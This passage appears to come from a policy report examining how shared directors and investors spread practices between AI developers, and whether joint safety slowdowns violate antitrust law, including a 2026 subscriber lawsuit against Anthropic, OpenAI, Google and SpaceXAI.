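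The damage depends on what leaks. If a competitor learns only that the capability exists, it knows the goal is achievable and may spend more on reaching it. Spies and criminals also learn whose weights are worth stealing. A description of how Alder trained the model is worse, because a competitor could then reproduce the capability without stealing anything. Leaked weights are worse still, because whoever has them can use the model immediately.

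A shared director adds only one person to those who know a company's secrets, but that person also sits on a competitor's board and may reveal something without meaning to. If Ms Ortiz urges Birch to start testing its models for hacking ability, Birch's other directors may guess what Alder has found. A cloud partner could add many more people, some of whom have the technical skill to understand what they see.

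Sharing information with only a few people can also weaken oversight. Directors cannot sensibly approve a release if managers hide the test results from them, and outside experts cannot check results they have never seen. But directors and outside experts need different amounts of detail. Alder's board can decide to delay the model once it knows that the model can break into networks and how reliable the tests were. It does not need to know which training data produced the ability, the detail that would help Birch most.

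## Do shared directors and investors spread safety practices?

Shared directors spread both good and bad practices between companies, but they probably had little to do with the spread of safety frameworks among AI developers. Seven large developers published a framework between September 2023 and February 2025. Government summits, common advisers and the published frameworks themselves explain this better than shared directors or investors do. In the clearest cases of investor pressure on an AI developer, the investors wanted something other than safety.

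### Takeover defences in the 1980s

In 1991 the sociologist Gerald Davis showed how the "poison pill", a defence against hostile takeovers, spread among the largest American companies. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply once a hostile bidder owns more than a set percentage of the company, which makes the takeover far more expensive. In that study, as summarised in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (Chu and Davis, 2016), a company that shared a director with one earlier adopter took up the pill at a rate about 60% higher than a company with no such link. The rate was more than twice that of an unlinked company with three links, and about 2.5 times with six.

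Not every practice spreads through shared directors. In 1997 Davis and Henrich Greve compared the poison pill with the "golden parachute", a large payment promised to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. The pill spread quickly through shared directors, but the parachute spread slowly, mostly between companies in the same city. Davis and Greve linked the difference to how legitimate each practice seemed to the people adopting it.

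The network of shared directors has also become much thinner. In 1974 more than 90 people each sat on at least five large American boards, but by 2012 only one person sat on five S&P 500 boards. Chu and Davis simulated the spread of the poison pill over twenty quarters, using the board links of 1982 and then those of 2010. In the tenth quarter, two-thirds of the companies adopting the pill in the 1982 network had links to three or more earlier adopters, compared with one in four in the 2010 network. Total adoption differed less, at 62% of companies in the 1982 network and 50% in the 2010 network. A practice can still spread through a single link, but companies now rarely hear of one from several boards at once, and AI developers are even less likely to because they share hardly any directors.

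### Backdated options and misstated earnings

A stock option usually lets an executive buy shares at the price on the day the company grants it. In backdating, the company pretends it granted the option earlier, when the price was lower, which gives the executive an instant gain. Companies kept this secret, so they are unlikely to have copied it from each other's public reports.

Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009) found in *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks* that a company was more likely to start backdating stock options if one of its directors sat on the board of a company that already did. The increase was about a third of the average likelihood, so if the average chance were 9%, the increase would be about three percentage points. Sharing an auditor or a location with a backdater also helped explain which companies started.

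Misstated earnings show a similar pattern. *Board Interlocks and Earnings Management Contagion* (Chiu, Teoh and Tian, 2010) used a government list of companies that had to correct their accounts between 1997 and June 2002. A company was twice as likely to misstate its earnings if it shared a director with a company that was misstating its own, and less likely to if it shared a director with an honest company. The effect was stronger if the shared director chaired the board or sat on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts.

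Directors might therefore spread a safety practice most effectively if they oversee the relevant work. A director who chairs Birch's safety committee could do more with what she learned at Alder than one who only attends full board meetings.

### Spread or resemblance?

Two companies with a common director may behave alike because they were already alike before they shared the director. For example, two companies with careless accounting may both look for directors who don't ask many questions and choose the same person, even though neither company learned its practices from the other.

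Chiu and colleagues tested whether companies planning to misstate their earnings sought out directors from companies that had already done so. If they did, the effect of sharing a director should have been stronger for new arrivals, but it was not. However, their draft reported that the effect weakened once they allowed for the matching of directors' characteristics. The published version, *Board interlocks and earnings management contagion* (2013), reports that the result is robust to matching between companies and directors. It also found that deliberate misstatements spread more than honest errors.

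*Board interlocks and the diffusion of disclosure policy* (Cai, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2014) uses the order of events to study companies that stopped publishing quarterly profit forecasts. Companies were more likely to stop if they shared a director with one that had already stopped, particularly if the director had seen the decision turn out well. This is probably the most encouraging result for safety, because it supports the idea that Ms Ortiz could persuade Birch to copy a delay that had gone well at Alder.

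A change in the law provides a stronger test, as with Italy's ban on shared bank directors. *Peer Effects in Corporate Governance Practices* (Marcus, 2021) describes research on state laws, passed at different times, that require shareholders to approach the board before suing directors on the company's behalf. According to York University, companies not covered by the laws still changed their practices if they shared a director with a company that was covered.

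Shi (2025), in *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions*, relied on birthdays. Many American companies make directors retire at a fixed age, often 72, so some links end for reasons that have nothing to do with either company's plans. Shi checked whether companies then stopped copying each other's financial decisions. A shared director raised the likelihood of copying by these amounts:

| Decision | Increase (percentage points) |
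|---|---|
| Starting to pay a dividend | 0.27 |
| Issuing new shares | 0.64 |
| Raising the dividend by 20% or more | 1.01 |
| Splitting the stock | 1.07 |

If 100 companies each shared a director with a company that had just split its stock, about one more of them would split its own stock than without the link. The effects on four other decisions, such as cutting the dividend, were not statistically significant. Shi also found no effect of the director's age in the same pairs of companies after their link had ended, which makes it less likely that the retirement itself caused the change.

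Shi found less copying when the shared director was a senior executive or sat on many boards, and more when the director was an experienced outsider. Shi assumes that the linked companies did not compete directly, since the law bars direct competitors from sharing directors. A competitor's director may speak less freely, and a board may be more suspicious of that director's advice if it would delay the company's products.

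### Cybersecurity and carbon emissions

Research on dividends and accounts provides little evidence about whether a company becomes safer. Two recent studies measured outcomes closer to safety, and both found that copying other companies' practices can have unwanted results.

*Asymmetric Learning Effects of Chief Information Officer Outside Board Appointments* examined data breaches at public companies from 2005 to 2022. A chief information officer runs a company's computer systems. Companies that appointed another company's information officer to their board became less likely to suffer a breach, but the officer's own company became more likely to. The researchers think these officers spend their time on the outside board teaching and solving problems while still working full-time at their own company. The appointing company benefited even when the officer's own company had suffered a breach,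 presumably because the officer had learned from it.

If an AI developer's head of security joined a competitor's board, the competitor might become safer in a way that harms the developer. Section 8 might not prevent a head of security or a head of research from taking such a seat.

Burzynska, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Board Networks and Corporate Carbon Emissions*, studied 1,952 companies in 48 countries. When new carbon rules affected one company, companies linked to it indirectly, through the board of a third company, cut their total emissions by about 9%, but their emissions relative to their size did not improve. They had apparently sold or shrunk their dirtiest businesses instead of making them cleaner. Radboud University's *Environmental regulations reduces emissions, but impact on climate is limited* explains that directors given a new target often choose a quick solution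 because they lack the technical knowledge to change how the company works.

Boards may copy safety practices superficially. *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study about cybersecurity, found that directors without expertise often adopted recognised oversight practices that lacked substance, such as hearing regular reports. Similarly, if a director recommends a competitor's safety framework, the board could publish a similar document without hiring the people needed to run the tests it describes.

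### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. The documents use different names and thresholds but share the idea of deciding in advance which test results should trigger which safeguards.

| Published | Developer | Known link to an earlier adopter | Other pressure |
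|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | None, as the first | Outside evaluators; preparations for a British summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | No shared director or large common shareholder | British summit in November |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Google owned part of Anthropic | Seoul summit the same month |
| February 2025 | Amazon | Owned part of Anthropic | Deadline set in Seoul |
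| February 2025 | Microsoft | Financial interest in OpenAI | Deadline set in Seoul |
| February 2025 | Meta | A director's venture firm had invested in OpenAI | Deadline set in Seoul |
| February 2025 | xAI (draft) | Some investors in common with OpenAI | Deadline set in Seoul |

The order in which companies published safety frameworks does not fit their links to Anthropic well. OpenAI was the first to follow Anthropic, although its link to Anthropic was the weakest. Reid Hoffman had left OpenAI's board six months before any framework existed, and his other seat was at Microsoft, not Anthropic. Amazon owned part of Anthropic but published no sooner than Meta or xAI, which owned none of it.

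Safety practices are especially unlikely to have spread to Meta through its link with Marc Andreessen. In October 2023 he published a manifesto attacking the idea of existential risk from technology, so he had little reason to recommend a framework built around catastrophic dangers.

Google's investment in Anthropic is the best candidate for a case where ownership spread a safety practice. But Anthropic had published its safety policy on its website, so Google could have read it without investing. A board or ownership link would matter more for unpublished details, such as how a developer tests for a dangerous ability or how often its managers overrule the testers. There is no public evidence that investors have passed such details between developers.

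Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has closer ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. He once worked at OpenAI, founded the research group from which the evaluator METR emerged, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he left in 2024. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and became a board observer at OpenAI's commercial company. He did not serve as an Anthropic trustee and on OpenAI's board at the same time, but he knows how people at Anthropic think about safety and can now raise those ideas at OpenAI. It is too early to tell whether he has changed anything there, and the frameworks had spread long before he joined the board.

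### What else explains the spread?

The AI summits best explain when developers published their safety policies. Before its summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish theirs. At the Seoul summit the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs that month.

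The summits do not explain where the idea came from. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI. It helped develop Anthropic's policy and promoted the approach to others. Such an adviser can spread a practice among clients that share no director. The backdating of stock options also spread this way. *How Do Accounting Practices Spread?* found that a company's odds of backdating were 53% to 88% higher if its law firm had another client that backdated, even after controlling for shared directors.

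Safety practices could also have spread through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, two months before the first safety framework, so their safety staff could already compare methods there.

Companies also watch competitors without any formal contact. *Peer Group Governance* found that American companies' governance practices track those of the companies they name as peers, though this does not prove that one caused the other. For example, in October 2023 Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. She had no seat at Anthropic, but the decision was public. Sam Altman objected to the paper, which suggests that a director who praises a competitor's caution may not be welcome.

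Staff moves matter too, but their direction and timing cannot easily explain why OpenAI copied Anthropic. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before either company had a framework. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, moved to Anthropic in May 2024, after Anthropic had published its framework first. The founders' past at OpenAI helps explain why the two companies worried about similar dangers, but this is again a resemblance rather than a practice spreading from one company to the other.

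A link between companies might even slow the spread of safety practices through staff moves. Begley, Haslag and Weagley (2024) examined the résumés of more than 20 million American workers in *Directing the Labor Market*. After two companies began to share a director, the number of workers moving between them fell by about 20%, with the largest fall among skilled workers. If the same happened at AI developers, a shared director could bring safety ideas to a board, but fewer safety researchers would move between the companies, and they would probably have brought more ideas than the director.

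The question has been harder to study since January 2026, because a developer that publishes a safety framework may now simply be obeying the law. A Californian law that took effect that month requires large developers to publish one, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models also push them towards doing so.

Weaker safety commitments can spread too. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. These changes don't require a shared director either, because both companies face the competitive pressure that the race models describe.

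### Have investors asked for safety?

Investors can spread practices between companies that have no director in common. *Traveling Governance Effect of Shareholder Activism* studied clawback rules, which let a company take back executives' pay, for example after it corrects its accounts. Companies tended to adopt these rules after other companies with the same large activist shareholders did. But activists buy shares to change a company and usually have voting rights, while Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic.

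Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on dangers from AI, is the investor most likely to have pressed for safety. He invested early in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. No public document shows that he made his investments conditional on particular safeguards, and Anthropic's safety framework came more than two years after that round. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer, including Anthropic, announced a pause.

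Tallinn may have influenced Anthropic in private. But shared views do not prove influence by an investor any more than by a director. An investor worried about AI will look for founders who share the worry, so the founders may have been cautious already.

Anthropic's later investors accepted unusual limits on their power, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders between them choose the whole board. Stokel-Walker quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic designed this structure, so the investors' consent shows that they would tolerate a company with a safety mission but doesn't show that they asked for one.

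Minority shareholders of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have proposed that the companies report on AI risks such as misinformation, but the proposals failed. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold most of the votes at their companies, so a proposal can fail there even if most other shareholders support it.

### When investors pushed the other way

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, after what Stokel-Walker describes as huge pressure from investors and a staff revolt. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

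The evidence that investors overrode safety concerns by helping to bring Altman back is weaker than people often suggest. An independent review concluded that the board had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. Employees also had their own reasons to want him back, including a planned sale of their shares. Still, investors with no vote on the board helped to reverse its most important decision. A future board that wanted to stop a dangerous release would have to expect the same pressure.

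Investors have also used funding conditions to push OpenAI to change its structure. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest as much as $40 billion, but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. SoftBank wanted shares in a conventional company, which doesn't imply that it wanted less safety. But the restructuring threatened to weaken the nonprofit that was supposed to put OpenAI's mission before profit.

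The strongest safety term in that restructuring came from California's attorney general, who obtained a written agreement letting the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Many other foundation directors also sit on the company's board, and Stokel-Walker quotes the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill's worry that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

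Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee intervenes. Anthropic's prospectus is unclear about who would make the final decision. A shared director might persuade either company to adopt a competitor's safety test, but would still depend on whoever makes the release decision to act on a bad result.

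## When does cooperation on safety become illegal collusion?

A developer can delay a dangerous model on its own without breaking competition law, but if it first gets its competitors to promise the same delay, it may break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors have a fair amount of legal room to share safety research and write common tests, but very little to agree to slow down. Four subscribers are now suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies made such an agreement in public in September 2026.

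### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 applies only when two or more separate businesses agree on something. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, because they are really one business. Google owns only 13.4% of Anthropic, so the law treats the two as separate competitors.

Companies can have an agreement without a contract. In another 1984 case, the Court said a plaintiff has to prove a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Suppose Alder's chief executive says over dinner that Alder will hold its next model until March if Birch does the same, and Birch's chief executive replies, "That works for us." They have an agreement, even if neither writes anything down.

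If Birch's chief executive says nothing and Birch releases its model in January, Alder has only made an offer. Section 1 does not cover an offer that nobody accepts, but such an offer can violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, even if it is made in public, and the FTC can pursue it. In 2010 the FTC settled such a case with the truck rental company U-Haul, whose chairman had used a public call with investors to invite a competitor, Budget, to raise its prices.

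### When competitors merely act alike

Competitors often do the same thing without agreeing to. If a published test shows that a certain kind of model helps hackers, Alder and Birch may each decide to delay releasing one. Birch may also delay because it sees Alder delaying and no longer fears losing customers. Delaying is lawful in both cases as long as each company makes its own decision.

In the 2007 case Bell Atlantic v. Twombly, telephone customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. Since then, a plaintiff has had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible before getting access to the defendants' internal documents.

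Lawyers call these extra facts "plus factors". Courts look for a motive to conspire, private contact shortly before the companies acted, and a sudden change in behavior that is hard to explain without an agreement. The most useful evidence is often that a company did something that would have hurt it unless its competitors did the same. A developer that slows down alone will probably lose customers, so if four developers slowed down at once, a court could more easily infer an agreement.

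Contact between competitors is, by itself, weak evidence of illegal collusion. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of a case against several guitar makers that had adopted similar pricing rules and attended the same trade association meetings. That court's decisions bind the judge in the AI case.

### Automatic illegality and the weighing of effects

Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". The plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants may not argue that it did some good.

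Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market. The defendants can then point to benefits for competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can respond by showing that a milder agreement would have achieved the same benefits. If the plaintiff cannot, the court weighs the harm against the benefits.

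An agreement to improve products more slowly resembles a limit on output. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler, which reported the cartel, not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Pollution controls protect the public, whereas the technology that AI developers would hold back may endanger it. But an American court probably could not give this difference much weight.

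The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States is an obstacle to defending an agreement between competitors on safety grounds. The society forbade its members to discuss prices with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider that argument. Under the rule of reason, judges ask how an agreement affects competition, and only Congress can decide that competition itself is too dangerous.

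AI developers would therefore have to defend an agreement by its benefits to competition. They could argue that customers cannot judge for themselves whether a model is safe, and that a common test lets them compare models. That is a good reason for a common test, but hardly a reason for competitors to agree on how capable their models may become.

Courts normally treat a practice as automatically illegal only when they know it well, and no court seems to have judged an agreement to slow down for the sake of AI safety. A judge might therefore apply the rule of reason, which weighs a practice's effects on competition. Even then, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* would prevent the developers from using their main argument, that racing is dangerous.

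### Exchanging information

Sharing information can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act even when the companies have not agreed on prices or the pace of development. Courts judge the exchange by its likely effects. An exchange is riskier when there are few competitors, when the information concerns current or future plans, and when customers cannot see the information. There are few leading AI developers, so private exchanges between them deserve care.

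If Alder describes to Birch a trick that hackers use to get past a model's safeguards, Birch can protect its own model and competition hardly suffers. If Alder also tells Birch when its next model will come out and how much computing power went into it, Birch learns how long it can safely wait before releasing its own. Sharing this second kind of information can also be evidence of a wider agreement.

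Applied to AI developers, these rules would probably give the following results:

| What the developers do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Each delays its own model after reading the others' published test results | Lawful, since nobody has agreed to anything |
| They warn each other about attacks and security flaws | Probably lawful |
| They write a common safety test, and each decides what to do with the results | Probably lawful |
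| They promise not to release any model that fails the test | Uncertain, and safer if the test is objective and targets a specific danger |
| They agree on a maximum rate of improvement | Probably illegal, perhaps automatically |
| They agree on release dates or prices | Illegal automatically |

### A shared investor as the hub

Competitors can also reach an agreement through somebody else. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, one party, the hub, deals separately with several competitors, the spokes. The competitors must also have an agreement with each other, which lawyers call the rim. Without a rim, the deals are separate, and courts usually judge them under the rule of reason.

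The toy retailer Toys "R" Us acted as the hub for collusion among toymakers in the 1990s. It wanted them to stop selling their popular toys to discount warehouse clubs. No toymaker wanted to give up those sales while its competitors kept theirs, so the retailer passed assurances between them, and each agreed on condition that the others did too. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's decision against the retailer in 2000.

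A venture firm with a director on each of two boards could do the same. Suppose a partner at one such firm, Heron, tells Alder's board that Birch would postpone its coding assistant if Alder postponed its own. Alder agrees, and another Heron partner tells Birch. Alder and Birch have never spoken, but each has made a promise that depends on the other's, and Heron has joined the conspiracy. It would hardly matter whether Heron wanted higher profits or sincerely believed that both products needed more testing.

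Heron could lawfully urge both companies to test more if it spoke to each separately and let each decide without knowing the other's answer. But a company is much more likely to accept a costly delay if it knows that its competitor will too. An investor who wants to slow a race is therefore under pressure to tell each company that the other will delay, which turns the advice into a conspiracy.

### The pacing proposals of September 2026

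The idea of a joint slowdown had been developing since the summer. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the signatories asked the government to support a global effort to slow the development of AI by AI systems. The request was almost certainly lawful, because the Supreme Court has since 1961 protected competitors that lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

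On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for "industry-wide coordination" and limits on the rate of progress, so that developers could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei recognised the antitrust problem and asked the US government to mediate the discussions between developers "or at least enable" them, and to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

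The other developers' leaders replied the same day, according to the plaintiffs' account summarised in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman also backed Amodei and promised that OpenAI would take the first step in the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed in July.

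Altman disagreed with Amodei about the law. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Altman said on 14 September that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Lehane did not expect to need a waiver either.

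### Buist v. Anthropic

The lawsuit followed on 18 September, in federal court in California. The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country. Their only claim is under Section 1. They want triple damages, the usual award in a successful private antitrust case, and an injunction against the alleged agreement.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to a private agreement that replaces competition with "collective restraint". They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

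The plaintiffs' case relies on public statements and press reports. Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. They also allege that company representatives have met regularly in a working group since July.

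Companies can conspire by accepting an invitation to join a plan when they all know that it needs everyone's participation. In the 1930s, the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to set minimum ticket prices at other cinemas. Each distributor could see that the others had received it. They then imposed very similar terms, and in 1939 the Supreme Court held that they had conspired, although nobody had proved that they discussed the plan with each other.

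But the distributors changed their contracts, so the Court could see what they had accepted. The AI developers had not announced a common limit when the subscribers sued. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because "Dario is right" may mean only that Musk shared Amodei's opinion, and Lehane did not mention the company as part of the talks. Altman's commitment is more specific, but it would still prove little if OpenAI could take the first step alone.

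The plaintiffs also argue that asking for an antitrust waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. But a careful company would also ask before agreeing to anything, and Altman may have meant that OpenAI would start only on work that was already legal. The working group's records would be much better evidence. The case is weak if its members discussed tests and security flaws, but strong if they discussed how long to hold back their next models.

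Harm is also hard to prove. Subscription prices did not rise, so the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that subscribers pay the same for a product that improves more slowly than it would have. If the delay made a $20 subscription worth $19, the overcharge would be $1 a month, or $3 after damages are tripled. To calculate the real figure, an expert would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement. As Levine notes, the plaintiffs concede that no effect on products had appeared when they sued. They may therefore have a better chance of an injunction, which requires only a threat of harm, than of damages.

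By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had replied. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is on 23 December before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins. No court has yet certified a class or ruled on whether the alleged agreement existed.

### Would Google's stake help to prove an agreement?

Google is a defendant and owns a large part of Anthropic, another defendant. It probably still owns the SpaceX shares it bought in 2015, too. A lawyer for the subscribers could argue that Google had a motive to protect Anthropic's profits and many chances to discuss a slowdown.

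Google could use the same facts in its defence. It supplies Anthropic with computing power, so the two companies' staff have to talk, and calls and meetings between them are not suspicious in themselves. A court would want to know what they discussed. Delivering chips is ordinary business, but the cloud contract gives them no reason to discuss when the next version of Gemini should come out.

Google's stake in Anthropic also weakens the argument that Google would never have slowed down alone. Suppose Google delays a model and loses $100 million in profit, half of it to Anthropic. Google's 13.4% share of Anthropic's $50 million gain is worth $6.7 million. The delay therefore costs Google slightly less than it would cost a company with no stake, which makes it slightly less suspicious. But Google still loses more than $93 million, so the stake explains very little of its behaviour.

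Above all, the stake is not evidence about OpenAI. No other defendant is known to own shares in OpenAI, though OpenAI revealed the talks. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes them more natural hubs, but none of them is a defendant. They also have no obvious motive, because all three sell chips or computing power to AI developers, and a slowdown could reduce demand for both.

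### Coal companies and their shareholders

The closest precedent involving shared owners and a social aim is Texas v. BlackRock. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. According to the states, the three owned large stakes in competing American coal producers, and together held about 30% of Peabody Energy and 34% of Arch Resources. Each had joined at least one international climate initiative. The states alleged that the fund managers had used their shares to press the producers to mine less coal, and that this had raised electricity prices.

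The states argued under Section 7 of the Clayton Act that the fund managers had used their shares to reduce competition and so could not claim the exemption for passive investors. They also argued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act that the three managers had agreed with each other to push for lower output. The fund managers replied that they had made no such agreement and that each had its own reasons for talking to companies about climate risk. In May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement supporting the states' reading of the law.

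In August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle dismissed a few claims under state law but let most of the case continue, including both federal claims. He held that the states had alleged enough to investigate, even though the fund managers' public commitments had an innocent explanation. He did not find that the managers had conspired. Vanguard settled in early 2026, agreeing to pay $29.5 million and to accept limits on how it deals with the companies it invests in.

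The decision gives the subscribers some support, because Kernodle treated public commitments to a social goal as possible evidence of an agreement. The decision would be harder to use against the investors in AI developers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street could vote against a coal company's directors, while Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic. The coal companies' owners also allegedly pressed reluctant managers to produce less, whereas in AI the managers themselves proposed the slowdown.

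The case is more of a warning to investors who might press for safety in future. A fund that owns shares in Alder and Birch can tell each company that it worries about dangerous models. But if it joins other funds in a public campaign to make both train smaller models, it will probably have to defend the campaign in court.

### The government's reaction and the November proposals

The Trump administration gave the companies little hope of a waiver. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. Attorney General Todd Blanche would not judge the request before consulting the rest of the administration. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation altogether.

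The companies nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, which administration officials dismissed as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some competitors agree. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name" because the largest companies would write safety rules for everyone else.

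On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more concrete proposal, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

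Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

This exchange is closer to a negotiation than the one in September. A shared measure would also solve a classic cartel problem, that members cannot tell who is cheating. The developers need one for an honest reason too, since nobody can verify a safety limit without it. Still, Kaplan rejected the proposed measure, so the two companies had not settled on terms. Both sides published their views, so outsiders can at least see what they propose. If the developers adopted a common ceiling by themselves, the subscribers in Buist would have the specific commitment that their case has so far lacked.

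### Does cooperation need a waiver?

Many lawyers think cooperation on safety does not become illegal collusion. Lehane points out that airlines already share sensitive safety information, and that the Obama administration confirmed that companies may exchange information about cyberattacks. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The airline and cyberattack examples are good precedents for companies warning each other about dangers, but poor ones for companies agreeing to slow AI development, because airlines that share reports of near misses do not also agree on how many flights to run.

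Others want official guidance. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed the special exemption that some of the largest AI companies wanted, and the most common answer was that advice from the agencies would help. The Justice Department can already say in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a company's plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against competition at all after the engineers' case.

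The agencies can promise not to sue, whether through guidance or the waiver Amodei requested, but they generally cannot stop private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing. Apart from a few special laws, such as one for emergency defence agreements, only Congress can give that protection. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would create antitrust exceptions for cooperation on AI safety. Some senators oppose it, including Josh Hawley, who said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

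Amodei argues for a waiver on the grounds that a developer that slows down alone would hand the lead to someone less careful, and that lawyers may forbid even useful conversations if the law is unclear. Anthropic also disputes that the plan would protect the largest companies. A post in The Code/X Archive, written from Anthropic's side, says that the company would slow only the very best models and leave developers that are catching up unconstrained. That would make a lasting cartel less likely, since other developers could overtake its members. The agreement could still be illegal, because competitors that agree to limit their output can break the law even if outsiders remain free to expand.

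Critics of both large companies and private deals would let the government set the pace of AI development. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". One of the Chamber's experts argued that AI needs regulation in advance because developers' own incentives had proved inadequate. If Congress or an authorized agency set a limit, each developer would obey it separately, so there would be no agreement for Section 1 to forbid. Elected officials, rather than the companies that profit, would also decide how much progress to give up for safety.

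Relying on government to limit AI development may take too long. Yildirim reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune expected passing anything on AI in the near term to be "challenging", and the president opposes regulation. A government limit would also bind only companies within its reach, while a private agreement could in principle include foreign developers. Those who think the danger is urgent therefore see a private agreement as the only way to slow development soon. But if developers made one without an antitrust exemption, any of their subscribers could ask a court to block it.

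## Which safeguards and reforms could help?

Most safeguards against links between competitors restrict votes or information but don't change the investor's financial interest. Of the common ones, only a limit on ownership reduces a company's incentive to compete less hard with a rival it partly owns. Information barriers seem to have worked in some banks and failed in others. Independent evaluators could pass along much of the safety knowledge that a shared director might, and they would need to see far less of each developer's business.

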